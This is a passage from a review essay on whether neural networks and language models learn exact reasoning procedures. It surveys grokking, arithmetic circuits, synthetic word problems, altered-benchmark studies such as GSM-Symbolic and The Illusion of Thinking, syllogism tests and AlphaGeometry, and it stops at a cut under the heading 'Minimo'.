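Training does reach an exact general procedure on at least one task, modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 8 = 5. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 hours, which gives 12,769 pairs of numbers. They trained a single-layer Transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

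By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles and adds them with the trigonometric identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

On a 12-hour clock, the method works as follows for 9 + 8:

1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 8 becomes 240°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.5, and their sines are −1 and −0.866.
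2. The identities give the cosine of the sum as 0 × (−0.5) − (−1) × (−0.866) = −0.866, and its sine as (−1) × (−0.5) + 0 × (−0.866) = 0.5.
3. Each possible answer, with angle γ, gets the score cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ, which equals cos(α + β − γ). For 5, at 150°, the score is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. For 4, at 120°, it is 0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866, and for 11, at 330°, it is −1.

The answer 5 has the highest score. The method never has to subtract 12, because sines and cosines repeat after a full turn.

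On a single clock with 113 hours, the right answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998. The network avoids this near-tie by using five clocks at once. Adding 1 moves their hands by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps, where a step is 1/113 of a circle. Only the right answer gets the top score of 1 on all five. If the clocks count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, and the number after it scores about −1.97.

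Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five made them better. This is much stronger evidence than a high test score because it shows which procedure produced the answers. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) analyzed a simpler network, also found a solution made of trigonometric waves, and derived the weights on paper. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a second method that some networks use, which researchers have named "Pizza" to distinguish it from the first, the "Clock".

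The late jump in accuracy was the end of a gradual process. Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies at many points in training and checked how well the network still did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes the deletion made little difference, because the network had memorised the answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 the deletion did increasing damage, so the network was already moving to the trigonometric method, although its test results hardly changed. From then until about pass 14,000, the network lost the memorised answers and its test accuracy rose sharply.

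Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks all the weights, kept changing the networks even after they answered every training pair correctly. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising part of the network, though it only hypothesises that no other parts matter.

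The experiment shows that training on examples can produce an exact procedure that nobody put into the network or its data. It doesn't test extrapolation, because the network has a separate input for each of the 113 numbers and can't receive a larger one. The test pairs also came from the same table as the training pairs, and each number appeared in about 34 training pairs in each position.

### Arithmetic in language models

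Ordinary multi-digit addition seems to lead to a more piecemeal solution. According to *Clustering and Alignment*, Quirke and Barez found that Transformers split the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and use different algorithms for different positions.

Language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text are harder to study. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied comparison rather than addition. They gave GPT-2, a small language model pretrained on web text, sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a number above 32. On average, GPT-2 gave possible end years 81.7 percentage points more probability than impossible ones.

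They traced this to a small part of the network, where some components copy the start year to the end of the sentence and four late layers then raise the probability of later years. When they tested this by feeding the rest of the network a sentence whose start year ended in 01, the identified part still produced 89.5 per cent of the original effect.

GPT-2 also used this part for other "greater than" tasks, so it had not simply memorised sentences about wars. But the probabilities also dropped for end years more than 15 or 20 years after the start, probably because of how long wars and dynasties usually last in its training text, which has nothing to do with whether one number is greater than another. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and generalisation. This seems fair, so asking whether a network has "the rule" or "a shortcut" can be too simple.

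### Word problems made by a program

School word problems require several steps, and a solver has to decide which ones. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote a program that generates such problems together with step-by-step solutions, and trained models of the GPT-2 type on them from scratch. All calculations are modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give a short example, which asks how many organs a salt marsh has. In simpler wording, the problem reads:

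- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The solution starts with the 18 ilea. The marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which is 16 modulo 23. The marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, or 14 modulo 23. The walruses are irrelevant. The total number of organs per manatee is never mentioned in the problem, so the solver has to recognize that it is needed.

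Ye and colleagues trained one model on problems with up to 15 operations and another on problems with up to 21. Problems with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion different solution patterns, far more than a model with about 100 million weights could store. No pattern used for testing had occurred in training. The models solved 99 per cent of new problems of the same lengths as those in training. They also solved most problems longer than any in training, although accuracy fell to about 80 per cent on the longest.

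The model's solutions almost never included a quantity that wasn't needed for the answer. Since the model writes a solution from beginning to end, it seems to need a plan before the first step. Ye and colleagues looked for this plan with a probe, a very simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from the network's internal activity. They applied it after the model had read the question but before it wrote anything. The probe could tell whether a quantity was necessary 99.8 per cent of the time for problems with 15 operations, and 94.7 per cent of the time for problems with 23. It did much worse on a network with random weights, so the information came from what the model had learned.

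Other probes could detect which quantities depended on which, even when the question did not require this. The probes also helped explain errors. When a model computed an unnecessary quantity, the first probe had usually classed it as necessary before the model began to write. This is good evidence that information about what to compute is present before writing starts. A model with 16 narrow layers also solved longer problems than one with four wide layers and twice as many weights. Depth presumably helped because written steps can't replace the computation that happens before the first one.

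### A second look at the word problems

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 operations and compared different kinds of training solution. Always answering 0 would score about 15 per cent. The models gave correct final answers in the following percentages of problems:

| Solutions in the training data | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
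| Answer only | 87.6 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Steps from a different problem | 81.7 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| Correct steps, first 21% of the text scrambled | 99.9 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| Correct steps, first 29% of the text scrambled | 98.6 | 43.5 | 27.8 |

Without useful steps, the models could solve short problems but could not extrapolate to longer ones. Correct steps let them extrapolate fairly well, but the steps didn't have to be perfect. A model that learned to begin its solutions with scrambled words did as well as one that wrote everything out properly.

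Correct answers also became less reliable as evidence of correct reasoning as problems got longer. When the model trained on correct steps answered 15-operation problems correctly, its solution was invalid 0.5 per cent of the time. At 23 operations, this rose to 31.6 per cent. In about half of these cases the arithmetic was correct, but usually a step had used the wrong quantity. In the manatee problem, for instance, the solver should add the number of salivary glands to the number of ilea. It could add the number of manatees instead and still get 16, because the numbers of manatees and salivary glands are both 21.

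They also found a shortcut that could look like planning. Every training question asks about the last quantity in a chain, the one that no other quantity depends on. A model could therefore avoid unnecessary steps by working towards the end of the chain, without using the question. To test for this, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of a problem but asked about an earlier quantity. For problems with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that included an unnecessary step rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent. In a version with more irrelevant statements, it rose from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent. Nearly all the unnecessary quantities were on the way to the original end of the chain.

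So the models relied partly on the usual position of the quantity asked about. But more than 90 per cent of the correct solutions to the changed questions had no unnecessary steps, which would be surprising if the models ignored the question. These results support a weaker version of Ye and colleagues' claim that the models plan. The models' short solutions also depend heavily on the training data. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that computed every quantity, only 40 per cent of its solutions to 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps.

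### The "mirage" experiments

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more negative conclusion with an even simpler task. Its models apply two operations to short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In each problem, the model applies two operations in a row and writes the intermediate string before the answer.

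Training a model on "replace, replace", "replace, move" and "move, replace" covered each operation in both positions, but the model got the full solution to "move, move" right in only 0.01 per cent of cases. It always produced the correct intermediate string, but then seemed to continue as in one of the combinations from training.

Another test produced the opposite error. A model trained only on "replace, move" always gave the right answer to "move, replace", but its intermediate string was always wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order. For example, APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways. The model had apparently still applied them in the order used in training.

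Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. The results were similar across model sizes, and in pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion weights that the researchers fine-tuned on the task. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought can look like reasoning while only reproducing patterns from training, and that it breaks down outside those patterns.

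The experiments show convincingly that writing intermediate steps doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the operations separately. The general conclusion goes too far. It rests partly on a theorem of the form

test error ≤ training error + 2B × D + a term that shrinks as the training set grows,

where B is the largest possible error on one problem and D measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. This sets an upper limit on the error and does not imply that the error will be large. With no overlap, the limit is at least 2B, which says nothing, because the error can never exceed B. Word problems with 20 operations have no overlap with a training set that stops at 15, and the model trained on correct steps still solved 83.3 per cent of them.

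Zhao and colleagues also found that a model quickly learned the new combination with further training in which only 0.015 per cent of the data showed it. They take this as a sign that models depend on having seen similar patterns. It could equally mean that the model had already learned most of what it needed and lacked only evidence that the operations can be combined freely.

### When training yields the rule

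These studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them gives only tentative answers. One difference is whether a partial method improves accuracy. In SimpleLogic, a network can get many answers right by counting the rules in a problem, so training rewards that shortcut. In modular addition, knowing one of the two numbers doesn't help, because the other could lead to any of the 113 results. The only alternative to learning the rule is to memorise the answers, which weight decay penalises.

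Direct comparisons show that intermediate steps also make a difference. Besides the word problems, *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports a sorting task on which models trained with steps scored 92 per cent outside the training distribution, and models trained without them scored 18 per cent. SimpleLogic gave BERT only a "true" or "false" for each problem, without the steps leading to it. A worked solution with 15 steps gives a model 15 chances to learn how to do a single step. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) develops this idea into a theory, in which a model that repeatedly applies the same learned step can solve combinations it has never seen, provided each step resembles those in training.

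The models in the mirage experiments were trained on written steps and still failed, probably because their training data had too little variety. With only three combinations in the data, a model can learn each one as a separate routine and still fit every example. Marcus's network had the same problem with even numbers in 1998. A model trained on billions of solution patterns can't learn them one by one, so it has to learn parts that it can reuse.

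Easy examples may also help. Ye and colleagues included additional short problems because this made training faster. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why easy examples help models that are rewarded only for the final answer. In its setting, such training leads a Transformer to an efficient step-by-step procedure that also works outside the training distribution, but learning becomes intractable if the training data lack simple examples.

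Even under good conditions, models tend to learn the rule imperfectly. Accuracy on the word problems fell steadily with length, as it would if each extra step added a chance of error. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) trained models on problems with up to 32 linked calculations. Models that wrote out their steps could handle larger problems than models that answered directly, but they too had trouble well beyond the training range. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the experimental evidence on longer problems as mixed.

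### From logic exercises to other problems

All these tests stayed within one task. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (February 2026), Cao, Tan and colleagues asked whether training on abstract exercises improves reasoning about everyday subjects. As in LIME, the exercises covered deduction, induction and abduction, but they were harder. For deduction, the model had to find truth values that satisfy a set of logical formulas. For induction, it continued a sequence of numbers, and for abduction, it worked backwards from a goal to the facts that would make the goal true.

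The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which had already been pretrained on human text, so the experiment did not test learning from rules alone. Two larger language models generated the worked solutions for the exercises, and the researchers did not check the reasoning. The final tests included detective puzzles, logic questions in plain English and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia.

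Training on deduction raised Llama's score on the deduction exercises from 14 to as much as 70 per cent. The effect on the everyday tests was much smaller. The gain of 14.6 percentage points that Cao and colleagues highlight was the best result on a single test, which asks models to judge explanations. When the larger Llama model wrote the training solutions, the best average over the five tests was 58.7 per cent for Llama, up from 55.4, and 70.1 per cent for Qwen, up from 68.4. Of the 32 combinations of model, exercise and training method that used these solutions, 15 raised the average and 17 lowered it.

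Deduction training usually helped most. In one logic question, the original Llama model treated "if P, then Q" as "if Q, then P" and gave a definite answer. After deduction training with extra layers, it correctly answered that the conclusion was uncertain, but a version trained without the extra layers still got it wrong.

The exercises contain no facts about the world, so better reasoning habits are a plausible source of any gain. But the models also learned from their teachers' writing style, and on the everyday tests they generally did better with a teacher from their own family, even when the other teacher was better at the exercises. The study has no comparison with models trained on the teachers' answers to unrelated questions, which would help separate the effect of the logic from that of the style.

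## 2023 to 2026: large language models on altered problems and formal logic

A large language model may have been trained on the test questions and their answers, so researchers alter the questions. They change the names, the numbers or an irrelevant detail, or make the problem longer while keeping its rules. A solver that applies the rules should still answer correctly.

If accuracy falls on altered problems, something other than the rules was affecting the answers. The model may have memorised the original problem. But the new numbers may be harder to multiply, the extra detail may make the question ambiguous, or a longer solution may create more chances for error. With few questions, the fall may be due to chance. If accuracy holds, the model can handle that change, though perhaps not others.

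### GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. The researchers, most of them at Apple, tested 25 language models on these versions.

They also made some problems longer. In the original version of one, a 60-minute phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, for a total of 6 + 25 = 31 dollars. In a longer version, the price falls again to 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes, so the total is 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = 24 dollars. The longest version adds a 25 per cent discount on bills over 10 dollars, which reduces the total to 18 dollars.

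Another set of problems included an irrelevant detail. In one of them, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of these are slightly smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models:

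| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One added condition | Two added conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

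Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". The evidence for this was mixed even in 2024. Changing the names and numbers in problems had little effect on the scores of GPT-4o or Llama3-8b-instruct. Adding conditions greatly lowered the small models' scores but hardly affected o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to write a long chain of thought. Adding irrelevant details was the only change that substantially lowered every model's score.

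### Chance, larger numbers and ambiguous details

A score on 100 problems is imprecise. A model that can solve 80 per cent of problems of this kind will usually score between 72 and 88. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original 100 problems as exact when they tested whether the falls in score were statistically significant. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

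But they reject those assumptions. They think a solver that understands a problem should get every renamed version right, so there should be almost no chance variation to allow for. Gemma2-9b failed on some renamed versions of problems it had solved, which is good evidence that it was unreliable but doesn't show that it had memorised the originals.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 models whose weights anyone can download, using a statistical method that accounts for some problems being harder than others. Performance changed significantly for only eight of the 20 models. The new versions of the problems tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and this accounted for half of the eight cases. When the researchers changed the form of the worked examples before each question, the effect was no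 longer significant for five of the eight models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought that arithmetic was unimportant here. They found that 98.9 per cent of the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 per cent on the new versions. But in a solution with four calculations, that difference would lower the chance of getting all of them right from 95.7 to 93.4 per cent. That would explain about 2 of the 8 percentage points that the model lost.

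The irrelevant details caused much larger falls in accuracy, which neither chance nor arithmetic can explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests whether the details were really irrelevant. Apple had not released the problems containing them, so the study used a language model to write 945 new ones. A second model, GPT-5.5, then removed every problem in which a reasonable solver might use the extra detail, leaving 117. For example, it removed a problem that gave last month's sale price as well as the normal price, but kept one that mentioned days off in February and asked about a later month.

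On the unfiltered problems, accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in Apple's study. On the 117 filtered problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the version tested was the one available in 2024. The difference must therefore come from the choice of problems, not from later improvements to the model.

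Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole fall, though. In one of Apple's problems, Liam buys school supplies that now cost 291 dollars. The problem mentions that prices were 10 per cent lower last year and asks what he should pay now. o1-preview took off 10 per cent and answered 261.90 dollars, but the correct answer is 291. Llama-3-8B did no better after seeing eight worked examples that ignored such details, although these should have made the intention clear. Ambiguity probably explains most of the fall for GPT-4o and less of it for the small models.

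### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Apple researchers published a test of what happens when problems get longer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, studied reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used four puzzles that can grow while following much the same rules, and checked each move with a simulator:

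- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third. Only one disc can move at a time, and a larger disc may never lie on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
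- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

A short rule solves the Tower of Hanoi. To move n discs, move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, then move the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

Accuracy on every puzzle fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model started to write shorter chains of thought, though it usually had plenty of its token limit left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

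Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, although this takes only 11 moves, so something other than the length of the solution also mattered. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web. If so, the models depended partly on familiar examples, even though the prompt contained all the rules. But the puzzles also differ in other ways, and the researchers could not inspect the training data.

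Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which the language model Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to these impossible puzzles as failures. They have since removed the puzzles, but most models had already failed with three pairs, so the mistake does not change the overall result.

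Lawsen also argued that the models had reached their output limit. At about ten tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 discs but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs. Yet the models were already failing at eight discs, which take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the limit itself did not cause the failures, and suggests that the models cut long answers short. Some do write that the pattern continues and then stop. But stopping early does not explain why, with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

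The accumulation of small errors is a better explanation. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets T tokens in a row right with probability p^T. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. For p = 0.999:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.004% |

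A constant, very low error rate would therefore look like a sudden collapse. Shojaee and colleagues tested part of this explanation by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token. It still failed at eight discs, so unlucky random choices were not the cause. But the most probable token can also be wrong, and such errors accumulate too. However, a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve.

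Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. The models nearly always succeeded in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, which is a reasonable objection because the puzzle is well known.

The models could state the rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi but could not follow it reliably for hundreds of moves. Mathematics depends more on stating general rules than this test does. For example, a proof that 2ⁿ − 1 moves are enough for n discs takes a few lines and doesn't require writing out the moves. The tested models also date from early 2025, and later ones have proved research-level theorems.

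### GPT-5 on all 256 syllogisms

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion about three classes of things. For example, if some lawyers are presidents and no presidents are scientists, then some lawyers are not scientists. Each of the three statements has one of four forms: "all X are Y", "some X are Y", "no X are Y" or "some X are not Y". The classes can appear in the premises in four orders, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible syllogisms. Only 24 of them are valid, assuming that none of the classes is empty.

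Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano on all 256. They named the classes in four ways: with ordinary words, with double words such as "City_Socrates", with single letters, and with long random strings. They also checked whether the models' explanations were correct. The table gives the number of syllogisms out of 256:

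| Wording | GPT-5-nano, right answer | GPT-5-nano, right answer and explanation | GPT-5, right answer | GPT-5, right answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 250 | 160 | 255 | 239 |
| Double words | 252 | 230 | 255 | 234 |
| Single letters | 250 | 226 | 251 | 236 |
| Random strings | 247 | 222 | 256 | 231 |

GPT-5 correctly answered every syllogism whose terms were random strings. It cannot have memorised facts about those strings, so it must have used the form of the arguments. But 25 of its explanations were wrong, which is a serious weakness for mathematics, where the explanation is the proof. Puduppully and colleagues found the same problem in small models, which often reached correct answers to long word problems through invalid steps.

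Dong and colleagues go much further. They conclude from several arguments that no system that learns from data can reach what they call symbolic-level reasoning, however much data it has. Such reasoning would mean recognising every valid syllogism and finding a counterexample to every invalid one.

From "all A are B" and "all B are C", it follows both that all A are C and that some A are C. Dong and colleagues argue that a language model cannot fully accept both conclusions. The probabilities of the possible next words must add up to 1, so "all" and "some" cannot both have a probability of 1. But the probability of a word measures how likely it is to come next, not whether the resulting statement is true. A model asked about each conclusion separately can give "yes" a probability close to 1 both times.

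They also argue that training stops once a system answers everything correctly, so it can never go on to learn correct explanations. But training doesn't stop there, because a language model's penalty keeps falling as the probability of the right token rises, even if that token was already its top choice. For example, the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition learned the general method after it had memorised all the training answers.

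Training can also reward the explanation itself. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, trained small Llama models to write logical proofs, and counted a proof as correct only if every step was valid. The models first learned to imitate the steps of a classical search algorithm, then received rewards for their own steps through reinforcement learning. This training raised the share of correct proofs from almost zero to 93.5 per cent for one model with 3 billion weights. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 79.6 per cent with worked examples in its prompt but no special training.

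The remaining evidence comes from Euler Net, a network that solves syllogisms from pictures of circles. It scored 99.8 per cent on its standard test but only 56 per cent on circles drawn at random. Repeated training on its own mistakes raised the latter score to 97.8 per cent. It could still fail on unexpected pictures, and sometimes treated two half-circles as whole ones. Dong and colleagues reason that no training set can include every strange input, which is true, but a network that learns a general method does not need to see every input.

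The experiments show that two language models often gave wrong explanations and that one image network was fragile, but the general conclusion does not follow from these results. Zhang and colleagues had already written down weights with which BERT solves a simple kind of logic problem exactly, so a Transformer can at least represent such a procedure. Whether a Transformer learns this procedure depends on the training data and method.

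Dong and colleagues' alternative is a network that needs no training data. It represents classes as spheres and tries to arrange them so that the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no arrangement works, the conclusion follows. This is reasoning without experience in a strong sense, but people built the method into the network.

### Believable conclusions and textbook logic

People also find it hard to judge an argument by its form alone. One invalid argument is that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since grass needs water too and isn't a flower. Psychologists have long known that people accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion, and reason better when belief and logic agree. They call this a content effect.

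Language models can show the same effect. Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lampinen and colleagues, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, which tested PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, both now old. In the 2026 test, the choice of words changed GPT-5's score by at most five syllogisms out of 256. But Dong and colleagues did not design their syllogisms to have believable or unbelievable conclusions, so this is only indirect evidence that the effect has weakened. GPT-5-nano's explanations were clearly worst with ordinary words.

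Small models can be sensitive to notation. In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller and a larger version of the language model Flan-T5 on the same logic problems written in different notations. On one set of problems, the smaller model did better with a compact notation based on plus and minus signs than with English, while the larger model did best with English. The test had only 61 problems, so the exact ranking means little.

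If content effects show that a system cannot reason, then people cannot reason either. A more useful question is whether training can make a model follow the form of an argument when its content points the other way. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, compared four reasoning models with three other language models on 200 short arguments. Some were arguments on which textbook logic and everyday judgement disagree. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that agreed with everyday judgement:

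| Argument | Valid in textbook logic | Acceptable in everyday reasoning | Reasoning models | Other models with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining, and rain makes the ground wet, so the ground is wet | Yes | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| It is raining, so it is raining and cold | No | No | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | Yes | No | 1.3 | 40.0 |
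| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Yes | No | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | No | Yes | 36.3 | 80.0 |

The argument about the blue car is valid because, in textbook logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. The formula ¬A → (A → B) is a theorem of the three-axiom system. Few people would accept the argument in conversation.

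Ozeki and colleagues describe the low scores as poor everyday reasoning. For mathematics, the scores are a good sign, because they mean the reasoning models usually followed textbook logic even when the result sounded absurd. When the prompt asked for strict formal logic, all four models agreed with the textbook on more than 92 per cent of the arguments where formal logic and everyday judgement differ. When it asked for everyday judgement, the two OpenAI models still followed the textbook about half the time.

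Training made much of the difference. Two of the Qwen3 models came from the same base model, but only one was trained further as a reasoning model. On arguments that are valid but sound wrong, the reasoning version agreed with everyday judgement 2.5 per cent of the time, while the other version, using a chain of thought, did so 66.7 per cent of the time. Training on examples had evidently given the reasoning version a strong tendency to apply formal rules.

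Logic textbooks discuss all of these patterns, and the models were probably trained on many such discussions, so they did not have to derive those rules themselves. The everyday labels also come from the literature on logic and language, and Ozeki and colleagues have not yet checked them against the judgements of many people.

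## 2024 to 2026: systems that start from axioms alone

From 2024, several groups trained networks without human text, proofs or problems. DeepMind trained on a single, very large set of geometry problems that it had generated. Other researchers had the system propose its own theorems over repeated rounds, and soon had to decide which theorems were worthwhile.

### AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that proves theorems about points, lines and circles. Hard geometry problems often need an auxiliary point, which is a point the problem doesn't mention. A simple example is proving that if a triangle ABC has AB = AC, the angles at B and C are equal. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, creates triangles ABD and ACD, which have the same three side lengths. They are therefore congruent, so the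 two angles are equal. The proof is routine once D is there, but a program could add infinitely many other points.

Trinh and colleagues trained a network to suggest auxiliary points, using problems that a program made as follows:

1. The program draws a random figure using a fixed list of constructions. Suppose it draws a triangle ABC, then the perpendicular from B, which meets AC at D, and the perpendicular from C, which meets AB at E. The two perpendiculars cross at H.
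2. A deduction engine derives everything it can about the figure. One of its conclusions is that AH is perpendicular to BC.
3. The program traces this conclusion back through the derivation and keeps only what the proof uses. The proof needs D and E, because B, C, D and E lie on one circle and A, E, H and D on another, and comparing angles in the two circles gives the result.
4. The program checks which points the statement itself needs. H is the point for which BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB, so nobody has to mention D or E to state the theorem. The program moves them from the problem to the solution, where they become auxiliary points.

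The program starts with the auxiliary points and then finds a statement that leaves them out, so it never has to search for them. Lample and Charton used a similar reversal in 2019, when they differentiated random functions to get integration problems with known solutions.

After three days on 100,000 processors, the program had produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, 9 million of which used auxiliary points. A Transformer with about 150 million randomly initialized weights trained on all 100 million, then again on the 9 million. To solve a new problem, AlphaGeometry first runs the deduction engine. If the engine finds no proof, the network adds a point and the engine runs again.

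The test consisted of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, the best earlier program | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-designed rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

An average gold medallist does only slightly better on these problems. None of the problems occurred in the training data, so the network had not memorised the answers. The network added 11 problems to the engine's total after training only on random figures, while GPT-4, a much larger 2023 model trained on vast amounts of human text, added one. In one solution, the traceback showed that the problem's translation into AlphaGeometry's language contained an unnecessary assumption, so the proof covered a more general theorem.

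People still put a lot of geometry into the system. The engine starts from rules that include familiar theorems, such as the equality of angles on the same arc of a circle, rather than from Euclid's axioms. The list of constructions contains ready-made concepts such as the centroid of a triangle, and Trinh and colleagues say these concepts are why random figures led to many known theorems. They also built in algebra for lengths, ratios and angles. From a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for example, the engine deduces b = d, because both 2b and 2d equal a + c.

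AlphaGeometry's engine solved 14 of the problems without any learning. Its language cannot express about a quarter of the olympiad's geometry problems. AlphaGeometry is strong evidence that a network can learn to make creative-looking steps without human examples. It is weaker evidence about learning from axioms, because experts would have to build a new engine to extend the method to another field.

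### Minimo

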